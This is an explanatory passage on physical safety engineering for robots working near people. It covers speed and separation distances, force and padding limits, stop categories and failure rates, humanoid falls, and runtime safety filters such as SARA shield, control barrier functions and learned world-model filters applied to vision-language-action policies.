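For example, Svarny and colleagues list a safety setting for the UR10e that limits the robot's hand speed to 0.75 metres per second, its stopping time to 0.3 seconds and its stopping distance to 0.3 metres. The reaction time of 0.1 seconds and the last three distances below are assumptions.

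| Term | Meaning | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| v_H (T_R + T_S) | How far the person walks before the robot is at rest: 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 |
| v_R T_R | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake: 0.75 × 0.1 | 0.075 |
| B | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.30 |
| C | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor registers it | 0.10 |
| Z_H | Error in the measured position of the person | 0.05 |
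| Z_R | Error in the measured position of the robot | 0.01 |
| S | Total | about 1.18 |

The robot must therefore begin to stop when a person comes within about 1.2 metres. The person's walking accounts for more than half of that distance, so slowing the robot can shorten it only so much. The least restrictive setting of the same arm allows a speed of 5 metres per second, a stopping time of 1 second and a stopping distance of 2 metres. With the other assumptions unchanged, this increases the protective distance to about 4.4 metres, longer than many kitchens.

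In a small home, a robot that relies on SSM alone would spend much of its time standing still. SSM also depends on detecting people in time. Someone may come through a door less than a metre away, a child may run faster than 1.6 metres per second, and a person lying behind the sofa may not be visible. A robot can use SSM to move quickly in an empty room, but it still needs force limits in case its sensors miss someone.

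### Sensing contact and softening it

Many robots can detect a collision without sensors in their skin. The current in an electric motor indicates how hard the motor is turning, and the controller can calculate how much current the planned movement should need from the arm's weight and speed. If the motor draws noticeably more or less, something outside the robot is probably pushing against it. Other arms measure the twisting force, or torque, directly in each joint. The controller compares the torque with the expected value and stops the arm, or makes it back away, when the difference is too large.

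The torque threshold cannot be zero, since friction and small errors in the calculation would stop the robot constantly. Svarny and colleagues set one arm, the KUKA LBR iiwa, to react to an outside torque of 10 newton-metres. A push of 12.5 newtons triggers the reaction 0.8 metres from the joint, but at 0.2 metres it takes 50 newtons. The arm is therefore less sensitive to a hand trapped close to a joint.

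Contact sensing acts too late to do much about the first peak in force. In the chest example, the spring model predicts that the force peaks about 0.028 seconds after first contact. Han and colleagues measured average times of 0.028 to 0.041 seconds in impact tests on volunteers. The controller would have to detect the collision and the motors would have to slow the arm within that time, but slowing the arm may take 0.3 seconds in the UR10e setting above. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* cites experiments showing that stopping after detection hardly reduces the first peak. The robot must therefore already be slow enough when it touches the person. Sensing is still useful after the first peak because it can prevent the robot from squeezing the person for a long time.

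Other measures, such as making the arm lighter, reduce the first peak because they need no reaction time. If the arm's effective mass in the chest example falls from 10 to 5 kilograms, the speed limit for a free chest rises from 0.63 to 0.84 metres per second. The limit for a free hand hardly changes, because it depends mostly on the hand's own mass of 0.6 kilograms. For a clamped hand, the limit rises from 0.16 to 0.23 metres per second.

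Padding absorbs energy that would otherwise go into the person. In the tests by Svarny and colleagues, a soft cover reduced the force of free impacts by about 40%. They added a term for the padding to the energy equation, where k_s is its stiffness and d_s the thickness by which it can compress:

½μv² = F²/2k + ½k_s d_s²

A pad that compresses by 16 millimetres, with a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre, absorbs 0.38 joules of energy. A clamped hand can absorb only 0.13 joules before the force exceeds 140 newtons. The pad therefore doubles the calculated speed limit for the UR10e against a clamped hand, from 0.13 to 0.26 metres per second. It gives no further protection once it is fully compressed, and it is stiffer in some places, such as over its electronics. In the clamping tests, Svarny and colleagues could not separate the effect of the padding from that of the robot's own reaction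 to the contact.

Compliant joints have a spring between the motor and the arm segment it moves. During the first milliseconds of a collision, the person feels mainly the segment and not the motor. This can greatly reduce the force of the collision, because gears multiply a motor's resistance to being pushed backwards. However, a springy arm tends to wobble and is harder to position precisely, and a tensed spring can release its energy suddenly.

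Software can imitate some of this softness. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi programmed simulated arms to respond to a push as if they had less mass, which raised the permitted speed. But such a program has to measure the push and move the motors before the force peaks, while a pad works even if the computer has crashed.

### The object in the gripper

Even if the arm is light, padded and slow, a person may be hit by the object it is carrying. DGUV's information sheet on collaborative robot systems applies the limits to contact with the tool and the workpiece as well as with the robot.

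A heavy load increases the robot's effective mass. If the 10-kilogram robot picks up a 5-kilogram pot, its speed limit for a clamped chest falls from 0.28 to 0.23 metres per second. If it continued at 0.28, it would press with about 171 newtons instead of the permitted 140. The pot also adds about 49 newtons of weight, which a contact detector could register as a push unless the load is set correctly.

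Dropping the pot would be much worse than bumping someone with it. The pot would hit the floor with about 44 joules of energy if it fell from a worktop 90 centimetres high, while the limit for hitting a chest that is free to move corresponds to less than 1.6 joules.

A robot arm holding a knife can stab someone even if it stays within the force limit of 140 newtons. The specification also limits pressure on the breastbone to 120 newtons per square centimetre. On a knife tip with an area of one square millimetre, that would correspond to 1.2 newtons, roughly the weight of 120 grams, but the limit was not meant for anything so sharp. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* considers a force-limited robot that handles a knife, rejects it as a collaborative application, and says it "should be properly guarded."

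Stopping the arm does not make the blade safe either, because a person who walks into it can still be cut. A pan of boiling water can also scald someone while the arm moves at a speed well within every limit given here. A robot therefore needs different rules for different objects. It might carry a pan only with its lid on and only when nobody is near, and a knife only in a sheath. If it cannot reliably recognise what it is holding, its maker has to keep knives and hot pans out of its reach.

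## Stopping safely when a part or a program fails

The force and speed limits described above do not protect anyone if the program that applies them crashes. Manufacturers therefore add safety functions that can stop the robot whatever the policy is doing. A safety function is a function of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when somebody comes too close. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, divides a safety function into three steps: a sensor detects something, a logic unit processes the signal, and a switch responds, for example by cutting the power to the motors.

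### A stop that does not need the policy

If the only speed sensor on a joint breaks, the arm may move too fast while the sensor reads zero. Many robots therefore have two channels. Two sensors measure each joint, two processors calculate its position and speed, and each processor compares its result with the other's. If the results differ, the robot stops, because the comparison can't identify which one is wrong.

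ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls, grades their structure from category B to category 4. In categories 3 and 4, the safety function must still work after any single fault. Universal Robots, which makes the UR10e, has category 3 certification for its arms. A second channel does not help when a single cause, such as overheating, dirt or a short circuit, disables both channels. The standard lists countermeasures against such causes, worth 100 points in total, and IFA explains that a design in category 2 or above needs at least 65 points.

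The same processors can enforce fixed limits on speed and position, whichever policy controls the arm.

A crashed program may send no commands, so a watchdog timer stops the robot if no valid message arrives within a set time of the last one. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, used a watchdog on the wireless link to a humanoid. The link's safety protocol numbers its messages and adds a checksum, so the receiver can recognise an old message that arrives again. A camera feed without such numbering can freeze unnoticed.

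Brakes hold the arm when the motors lose power. In a spring-applied brake, an electromagnet holds the brake open while current flows, and a spring closes it when the current stops. A cut cable or an empty battery therefore closes the brake without any command.

### Three ways to stop

Engineers distinguish three stop categories, which have nothing to do with the structure categories above. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* defines them as follows:

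| Stop category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot loses power immediately | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled stop | Off |
| 2 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled stop | On |

In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the hand may leave its planned path. An arm that was going to pass beside someone's face might then hit it. Universal Robots' *Glossary* reserves this stop for when the robot exceeds a safety limit or the safety system has a fault. Category 0 stops also wear the brakes, and Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* advises using them only when unavoidable. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path and jolts a full glass less, but it needs working motors for a little longer.

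A protective stop starts automatically, for example when a person interrupts a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening). An emergency stop usually requires someone to press a button, so an unsupervised robot has to rely on protective stops.

The 2025 standard for factory robots also requires a normal stop, such as for the end of a shift, which should not accidentally release the load. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that this requirement should also discourage people from using the emergency stop for everyday stops.

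### How often a safety function may fail

ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function by its performance level (PL), from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if the function would not work when needed. A fault that only stops the robot unnecessarily does not count.

A fleet of 10,000 robots that run all year accumulates 10,000 × 8,760 = 87.6 million hours. Multiplying by the permitted rates gives the number of failures of one safety function across the fleet:

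| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per year in 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 876 to 8,760 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 263 to 876 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 88 to 263 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 9 to 88 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 to 9 |

The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. A toddler who is near the robot all day and cannot judge its movements would raise the required level. For factory robots, the 2025 standard sets default levels of d for the protective stop and c for the emergency stop, according to IBF Solutions. The standard also requires a reduced-speed function of level d that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. Designers may depart from these defaults if they assess the risks more thoroughly.

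A dangerous failure injures someone only if the function is needed while it is broken. Suppose the fleet has 50 such failures a year, a daily self-test finds each one after 12 hours on average, and a person needs the stop once in every 1,000 hours of operation. The chance that someone needs the stop during those 12 hours is about 1.2%, so across the fleet a person would need a broken stop about 0.6 times a year. Without the self-test, each fault would remain until somebody needed the function, and nearly all 50 failures would eventually leave a person unprotected. Force limits might still prevent an injury in some of those cases.

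Good industrial components can do much better than level d. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which the button and its wiring contribute 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the logic 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ and the two power switches 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The stop fails if any of these three parts fails, so the rates add up to about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would mean roughly two dangerous failures in three years across the 10,000 robots.

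These rates describe random hardware failures, which affect one robot at a time. But a programming error is present in every robot with the same software, so one bad update could disable the same function in all 10,000 robots overnight. The performance level of a stop also does not measure how often the policy will make a mistake that requires one.

### When switching off does harm

A gripper that needs power to grip will drop what it is holding when the power fails, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation forbids such drops. A spring that closes the fingers can prevent this, as can a screw drive that the load cannot turn backwards. A suction cup needs a valve that stops air from flowing back in. Some air still leaks past an imperfect seal, so the valve only gives the robot time to put the load down, and the arm needs enough backup power to do so.

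A gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails can also keep a finger trapped. If an arm has pinned someone against a wall, its brakes will hold the arm there. If the robot still has power, it can back away a few centimetres before the brakes engage. Without power, the trapped person must be able to push the arm away or reach a brake release with a free hand. Releasing every brake at once could let a raised arm sink onto the person, unless a spring or counterweight carries the arm's weight.

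If the robot stops after putting a pan on a lit stove, the robot may be harmless, but the stove keeps heating, so the safe state has to include the stove. The robot could turn off the burner before it stops, but only if it still works well enough. A more dependable solution is a watchdog in the stove that turns off the burner when the robot's regular signal stops. In a kitchen without such a stove, a cautious manufacturer would not let the robot light a burner while nobody is watching.

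### Robots that fall over

A dynamically stable robot needs power and active control to stay upright. A two-legged humanoid, for example, carries its weight high above two small feet, so its motors must constantly correct its posture. When the power fails, its legs fold or, if brakes lock its joints, it topples over stiffly.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a September 2025 report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, warns that a falling humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. It gives an average height of 163 centimetres and weight of 66 kilograms for current humanoids. If the centre of mass of a robot of that size drops by 70 centimetres, the fall releases about 450 joules, ten times the energy of the falling pot in the previous section.

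The study group found that specialised robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or stable on its own. An American standard for mobile robots, R15.08-1, does not exclude legged machines, but it covers tipping only when a load is too heavy or too far out. The group concluded that designers can reduce the risk of a fall but cannot eliminate it. Even a successful stop can be dangerous, because the robot may hit somebody as it steps sideways or swings an arm to keep its balance.

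The group also doubts that hourly failure rates are a good way to measure balance. Whether a robot stays upright depends on its posture, the floor and the push it receives, and it can fall even when no part has failed. A success rate under defined conditions would describe balance better. But the group found no standard test for the safety functions that keep a robot balanced. A committee had begun work on a safety standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1.

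Ding and colleagues at Siemens examined how much of the stopping chain existing methods can cover. Their robot, a Unitree G1, moved small cubes in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres with a light curtain across the open side. Detecting a person and sending the stop command took at most about 0.1 seconds under normal conditions. The robot then took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down first. Braking too hard can also tip it over.

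The worst-case total was about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 1.8 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the workspace. The robot may also be walking towards the person.

The researchers also cut the robot's connection in four different ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are far too few to show that dangerous failures are as rare as level d requires. The standstill also depends on the robot's own balancing program, which runs on an ordinary computer, and nobody has established how often that program fails dangerously.

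A robot can stop more safely at some moments than at others. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a G1 humanoid robot could stop safely from its current state. They recorded the robot taking an object from a conveyor cart and carrying it elsewhere, then simulated a stop from many of the recorded states and noted whether the robot fell or hit something. Stopping was mostly safe while the robot was walking, but risky while it was picking up or placing the object. The stopping program moved the arms to a fixed posture without accounting for the surroundings, so an arm could hit nearby equipment even when the robot kept its balance.

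In tests with data from the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but would have raised a false alarm in 30.0% of the safe ones. With a stricter threshold, it recognised more than 99% of unsafe states in simulation. Sun and colleagues argue that this satisfies SIL 2, a safety grade roughly equivalent to performance level d. That conclusion does not follow, because SIL 2 limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures, and the share of states classified correctly does not measure that rate.

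A humanoid could sit or kneel in a posture that needs no power and then switch off, which amounts to a category 1 stop. This saves the battery power it would use to remain standing. It is suitable when the battery is low or the network connection is lost, provided the robot keeps some charge in reserve and has clear floor around it. It does not help when the power fails suddenly.

A wide wheeled base stays upright without power as long as the robot's weight remains above the area between its wheels. Wheel brakes stop it from rolling away. The robot can still tip if it reaches too far with a heavy pot, and it cannot climb ordinary stairs, but for work on one floor a wheeled base removes most of the risk of falling when power is lost. A robot that balances on two wheels needs power to stay upright.

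**Falling with less damage.** In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise when a G1 can no longer avoid a fall. It gave an average warning of 0.41 seconds before impact and misclassified 0.06% of stable states. The network checks the robot's state 50 times a second, so the same rate in everyday use would mean about 108 misclassified states an hour. Everyday use should be easier, though, because the test data came from robots that the researchers had disturbed until they fell. The network raised no false alarms in controlled pushes of the real robot.

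Once the network predicts a fall, a second program takes over and turns the body so that sturdy parts land first. In simulation, the average peak contact force was 1,279 newtons with this program, compared with 4,036 for a robot that kept trying to walk. The improvement was much smaller on the real robot. The peak impulse (force multiplied by time, measured over 0.1 seconds) was 286.1 newton-seconds, 22.1% lower than the 367.1 for a robot whose joints merely resisted movement.

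SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) adds vision so that a robot can adapt its fall to the terrain. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another learned program, which braces the robot's arms in a triangle and spreads its legs to lower the body. Most of this work aims to protect the robot. SafeFall's training penalised blows to the robot's head and hands most heavily, and the program has no camera input to help it avoid a child on the floor.

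Padding protects a robot even when it loses power. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 42-kilogram humanoid covered with a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. The padded robot survived more than 30 falls, some after a power cut, while unpadded robots broke after one or two. The padding reduced the peak pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals.

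The robot also struck a punching bag with its arm, and padding reduced the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals (800 newtons per square centimetre). That is still more than three times the pressure that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a brief impact on the breastbone. The comparison is rough because the robot hit a punching bag rather than a chest, but a bystander may still be badly hurt even if the padding protects the robot.

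### Who may start it again

The danger that caused a stop may still be present after it. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, the stop stays in force until an operator has cleared the light curtain or released the emergency button and then confirmed this on a control panel. Standards for emergency stops and electrical equipment forbid an automatic restart. Resetting the robot should only allow it to move, and a separate command should start the movement.

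These procedures usually assume that somebody is nearby. Some arms resume work after a protective stop when a person nudges them, as Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes. That is convenient for a trained worker but a poor choice for a home, where a child or a dog might restart the robot by bumping into it.

When nobody is on site, who may reset the robot should depend on why it stopped. If it paused because someone walked past, it could reasonably continue by itself once working sensors confirm the whole area is clear. After a collision, a fall or a disagreement between the robot's two safety channels, a trained person should first find the cause. They could do this remotely only with a live view of everything within the robot's reach, including the floor, and that view must not depend on any sensor that failed. If the view is incomplete, someone has to go to the site.

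Before the reset, the robot should test its brakes and both safety channels. It should also check what it is holding, since the stop may have interrupted a grasp. Its first movements after the reset should be slow. Anyone working on the robot also needs a switch on its body that no remote command can override, because a remote operator may not see a hand inside the dishwasher.

A humanoid that gets up by itself after a fall is also restarting. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) presents a single program that lets a G1 soften its fall and quickly stand back up. This is useful in an empty laboratory, but in a home the robot may be lying on somebody or have a damaged leg. Unless it can rule out both, it should stay down until a person has checked.

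## Software that overrides unsafe movements

A safety filter is software that checks each intended movement and replaces it if it could lead to harm. Changing that one movement is often enough, whereas a protective stop interrupts the task and someone may have to clear it. The policy that chooses the movements can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because protection depends on the filter and a backup manoeuvre, such as braking. Both can be much simpler than the policy, so engineers can analyse them.

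In the 1990s, a software architecture for process-control systems called Simplex already used a backup controller to keep machines within safety limits, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). A high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine, and the backup takes over when a monitor detects that the machine is about to breach a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

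The software must switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from then on, given its inertia. Engineers shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move in one time step, and the backup takes over when the system leaves the smaller region.

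Engineers traditionally prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. A robot arm can use the same idea by checking its braking manoeuvre before every movement.

### SARA shield, step by step

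SARA shield is a safety filter for robot arms that work close to people. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues describe it in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. On their test arm, it repeated the following steps about every 6 milliseconds:

1. The shield takes the next 6 milliseconds of the intended movement and adds a failsafe manoeuvre that brakes the arm to a standstill along the same path.
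2. It divides this plan into short intervals. For each one, it calculates all the points that each segment of the arm could occupy and all the points that each part of the person's body could reach.
3. If the two sets of points overlap, contact is possible. The shield then checks whether the arm could clamp the body part against a table or wall, or between two of its own segments.
4. It compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit that depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the body part is free or clamped.
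5. If every interval passes, the arm makes the intended movement. If any interval fails, the arm rejects the new plan and brakes as set out in the last plan that passed.

If braking takes 0.3 seconds, a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second could be anywhere within 48 centimetres of its starting point. The shield adds a margin for errors and delays in measuring the person's position. The calculated sets of possible positions are deliberately larger than the true ones, so any inaccuracy makes the arm more cautious.

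The shield rules out clamping if the person cannot reach the table or wall, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if the arm is moving away from the surface. For sharp tools, the energy limit is 0.375 joules when an edge strikes a free hand but only 0.02 joules when the hand is clamped. Since energy grows with the square of speed, the arm may move more than four times as fast when clamping is ruled out.

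A blunt tool may hit a free hand with at most 0.49 joules, while a wedge may hit it with up to 2.0, which looks odd. The blunt limit comes from the industrial standard, and the wedge limit from the pig tests, which measured skin damage rather than pain. A person could therefore find a permitted contact quite painful.

The argument that the shield works indefinitely is a proof by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that it later has a plan that passed the check and ends in a standstill. If the next plan also passes, the arm follows it and again has a checked way to stop. If the next plan fails the check, the arm still has the braking manoeuvre from the previous one. The arm therefore always has a checked way to stop, whatever the policy proposes.

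To measure how much the shield slows the robot, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks, beside a stationary arm. They then simulated how much of its path the arm would have completed under different protections, compared with an arm that had none. The results for a blunt tool were:

| Protection | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 metres of the base | 6.8% |
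| Never exceed 0.25 metres per second | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

On the real arm, the shield achieved 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment.

The researchers also made the arm hit a force-measuring device 100 times, using four tool shapes and the settings for five body parts. No collision exceeded its force limit. In 145 collisions with a pendulum, the energy transferred always stayed below the chosen limit. However, they entered the position of the body part by hand in the force tests, so the results support the energy calculation but not the detection of people. The shield also limits only the first peak in force during a collision. To limit sustained pressing, the arm needed a separate force sensor and a program that reacted within 0.1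 seconds.

The proof depends on several assumptions that are easier to meet in a laboratory than in a home:

- The error and delay in measuring the person's position must stay within known bounds. The researchers used a motion-tracking system, whereas a home robot's cameras might miss someone entirely.
- No body part may approach the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second, the same walking speed that SSM assumes. Someone who grabs at a falling cup could exceed it.
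- The arm must follow its planned path within a known error, which a worn joint or an unexpectedly heavy pot could increase.
- The shield needs a map of everything a person could be clamped against, but people at home move chairs and leave doors open.
- The person must not move into the arm in a way that causes injury, because the energy check counts only the robot's motion.

A standstill must also be safe, which is not true if the arm has stopped while tilting a pan of boiling water.

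### Control barrier functions

SARA shield brakes the arm without changing its path. A filter based on a control barrier function can also steer the arm around an obstacle. The function, h(x), gives a number for each state x of the robot and its surroundings. The number is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe region. If u is the command to the robot and ḣ is the rate at which h changes, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

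ḣ(x,u) ≥ −α h(x)

where α is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

Suppose an arm moves straight towards a wall at speed v, and let h be its distance d from the wall. The distance shrinks at the rate v, so ḣ = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αd. With α = 2 per second, the arm may move at up to 1 metre per second when it is 50 centimetres away, but only 0.2 when it is 10 centimetres away. If the policy outputs a speed of 0.3 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 0.2 at 10 centimetres and leaves it unchanged at 50. Even if the arm always moves at the highest permitted speed, its distance after t seconds is its starting distance times e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

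A real arm has one such condition for each pairing of a guarded part with an obstacle. An optimisation program finds the command closest to the policy's output that satisfies all of them.

The example assumes that the motors can change speed instantly. With α = 10, the arm could approach at 1 metre per second when it is 10 centimetres from the wall. If its motors can slow it by at most 4 metres per second each second, it needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, so it hits the wall. The function therefore has to account for the motors' limits.

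The software also has to account for moving people. If someone 50 centimetres away walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the condition with α = 2 becomes v + 1.6 ≤ 1, so the arm must back away at 0.6 metres per second or more. If there is a cupboard behind the arm, there may be no command that satisfies every condition.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares such filters with Simplex. Filters that optimise each command can cause chattering, where the command switches rapidly back and forth. Simplex lets the main controller work only in the region where engineers have proved that the backup controller can recover, which may be smaller than necessary. The researchers enlarged this region by switching between several backup controllers. Their system kept a mobile robot safe when they deliberately introduced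 faults, and it also protected against errors by a controller that had learned from demonstrations.

### Finding the point of no return

Reachability analysis can compute the states from which no command can prevent harm. In the wall example, an arm that can slow by at most 4 metres per second every second will hit the wall if it is moving towards it at 1 metre per second and is less than 12.5 centimetres away. At half the speed, that distance is about 3 centimetres.

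The standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, calculates a value V for every state s:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) }

Here ℓ(s) is the margin to failure in the current state, and it is negative if failure has happened. The function f(s,a) gives the next state after action a. V is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. A filter can let the policy act while V is well above zero and otherwise choose the action that leads to the highest V.

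SARA shield also uses reachability, but it calculates forward from the present to find where the arm and the person could go, while the equation above works back from failures to the states that lead to them.

An exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 possible values each for distance and speed, the wall example has 10,000 states. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, so the same resolution would give 10²⁸ states. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V.

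### Learning to avoid spills from images

Distance to an obstacle does not indicate whether a robot will spill the contents of a bag. A person can recognise a spill in a picture, but it is very hard to write equations for the bag and everything in it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore trained a filter on images. It uses a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a set of numbers called a latent state and predicts how each action will change that state. A second network learns from labelled images which latent states are failures and supplies the margin ℓ. The researchers then approximated V using the world model's predictions, so this stage of training caused no further real spills.

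In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one run, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, whereas the failure classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs with each set-up, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%.

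The researchers also tested the filter on a real arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles. The world model was trained on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which sweets spilled. A deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a good policy, and it worked with Skittles bags of other colours.

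When the researchers replaced the Skittles with M&M's, the filter failed to prevent spills from two kinds of bag. For one, it began to override the movement too late. The new bags were stiffer, and the researchers suspect that the world model could not predict how they would move. A filter that appears to prevent spills in general may therefore work only on the kinds of bag in its training data.

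A world model can even predict impossible events. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes one that predicted, in an unfamiliar scene, that the robot would jump from a dangerous position to a safe one. The paper's filter treats states as unsafe when the world model is too uncertain about them. *When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a filter that compares each prediction with what the cameras then show and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. This filter can adapt only after an error has appeared, which may be too late if the model first errs by failing to predict a spill.

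Other researchers have made these filters less disruptive and more flexible. The filter by Nakamura and colleagues takes over completely when V gets too low. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that removes only the unsafe part of a movement, so the arm slides the bag along the table instead of lifting it. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid by providing an image of it, without retraining the filter.

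### Tests on vision-language-action models

Filters can also correct the movements of a VLA without retraining it. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to name the object the robot was most likely to hit. Their program located the object with depth cameras, modelled it as an enclosing ellipsoid and applied a control barrier function to the robot's hand. The calculation took about 0.4 milliseconds per step. They tested the program on SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenes with obstacles.

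The filter by Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, guards the whole arm and whatever it is holding. It divides the surroundings into small cubes, marks the occupied ones and calculates a smooth function that is zero at every surface and positive in free space. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, guards the gripper, wrist and forearm and tracks a moving object by camera. All three filters corrected versions of π0.5:

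| Filter | Runs without a collision, before → after | Tasks completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal, mostly moving objects | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tests counted collisions differently. Wilkinson and colleagues tested Hu and colleagues' method under the same rules as their own filter, and it avoided collisions in 73.0% of runs. Their filter allowed about a third as many collisions, but the two methods completed a similar share of tasks without a collision (52.1% with their filter and 54.4% with Hu and colleagues' method). Much of the improvement came from guarding the held object, without which their filter avoided collisions in only 76.7% of runs.

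Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real arm that put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The arm completed the task twice in a row, and the calculated safety value stayed positive throughout. This demonstrates the filter but doesn't measure its reliability. In Agarwal's real-world tests, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without.

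### Why collisions remain

None of these filters prevented every collision it covered, though a control barrier function should. Hu and colleagues prove that the robot's hand cannot hit the obstacle if the program identifies and encloses the obstacle correctly, but the rest of the arm had no protection. In practice, the program sometimes chose the wrong object or located the obstacle inaccurately. It also discarded the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre to remove stray measurements, and this can make an obstacle seem smaller than it is.

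Improving a safety filter's equations cannot protect a person the sensors do not detect. Wilkinson and colleagues found that collisions remained even with perfect simulated sensors, partly because some obstacles were never in view. A held object could also slip in the gripper and move outside the volume the filter was guarding. In a kitchen, an open cupboard door could hide a child from the sensors. A robot could treat every hidden space as if somebody were in it, but it would then often have to slow down or stop.

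In 6 of 624 simulated runs, Agarwal's filter protected the wrong object because the vision-language model gave a plausible but incorrect name. The average collision rate did not reveal this error, which could let the arm hit a glass even while the filter works perfectly on a vase.

When no command satisfies all the conditions, Agarwal's program executes the policy's original command. This keeps the experiment running but removes the protection when the robot has no safe options. Braking is usually a better fallback for a fixed arm, but it is not enough when a person is moving quickly towards the arm. It is also not enough for a humanoid that needs another step to stay upright.

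A filter can also prevent harm in a way that stops the robot from completing its task. Wilkinson and colleagues saw the policy repeatedly try to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In one group of tasks, their filter reduced the completion rate from 49.5% to 39.0%. Agarwal found that the share of runs in which the robot avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when the filter guarded several parts of the arm. Stalling can be dangerous too, as in the earlier example of the lit stove.

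Part of the problem is that a correction can move the arm into a position that the policy has had little training on. Hu and colleagues found that their policy behaved erratically when the filter pushed the arm higher than it had usually been in the training data. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training the policy on more varied demonstrations, which cover more of the positions into which a filter may push the arm.

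### Whether to trust a proof or a learned filter

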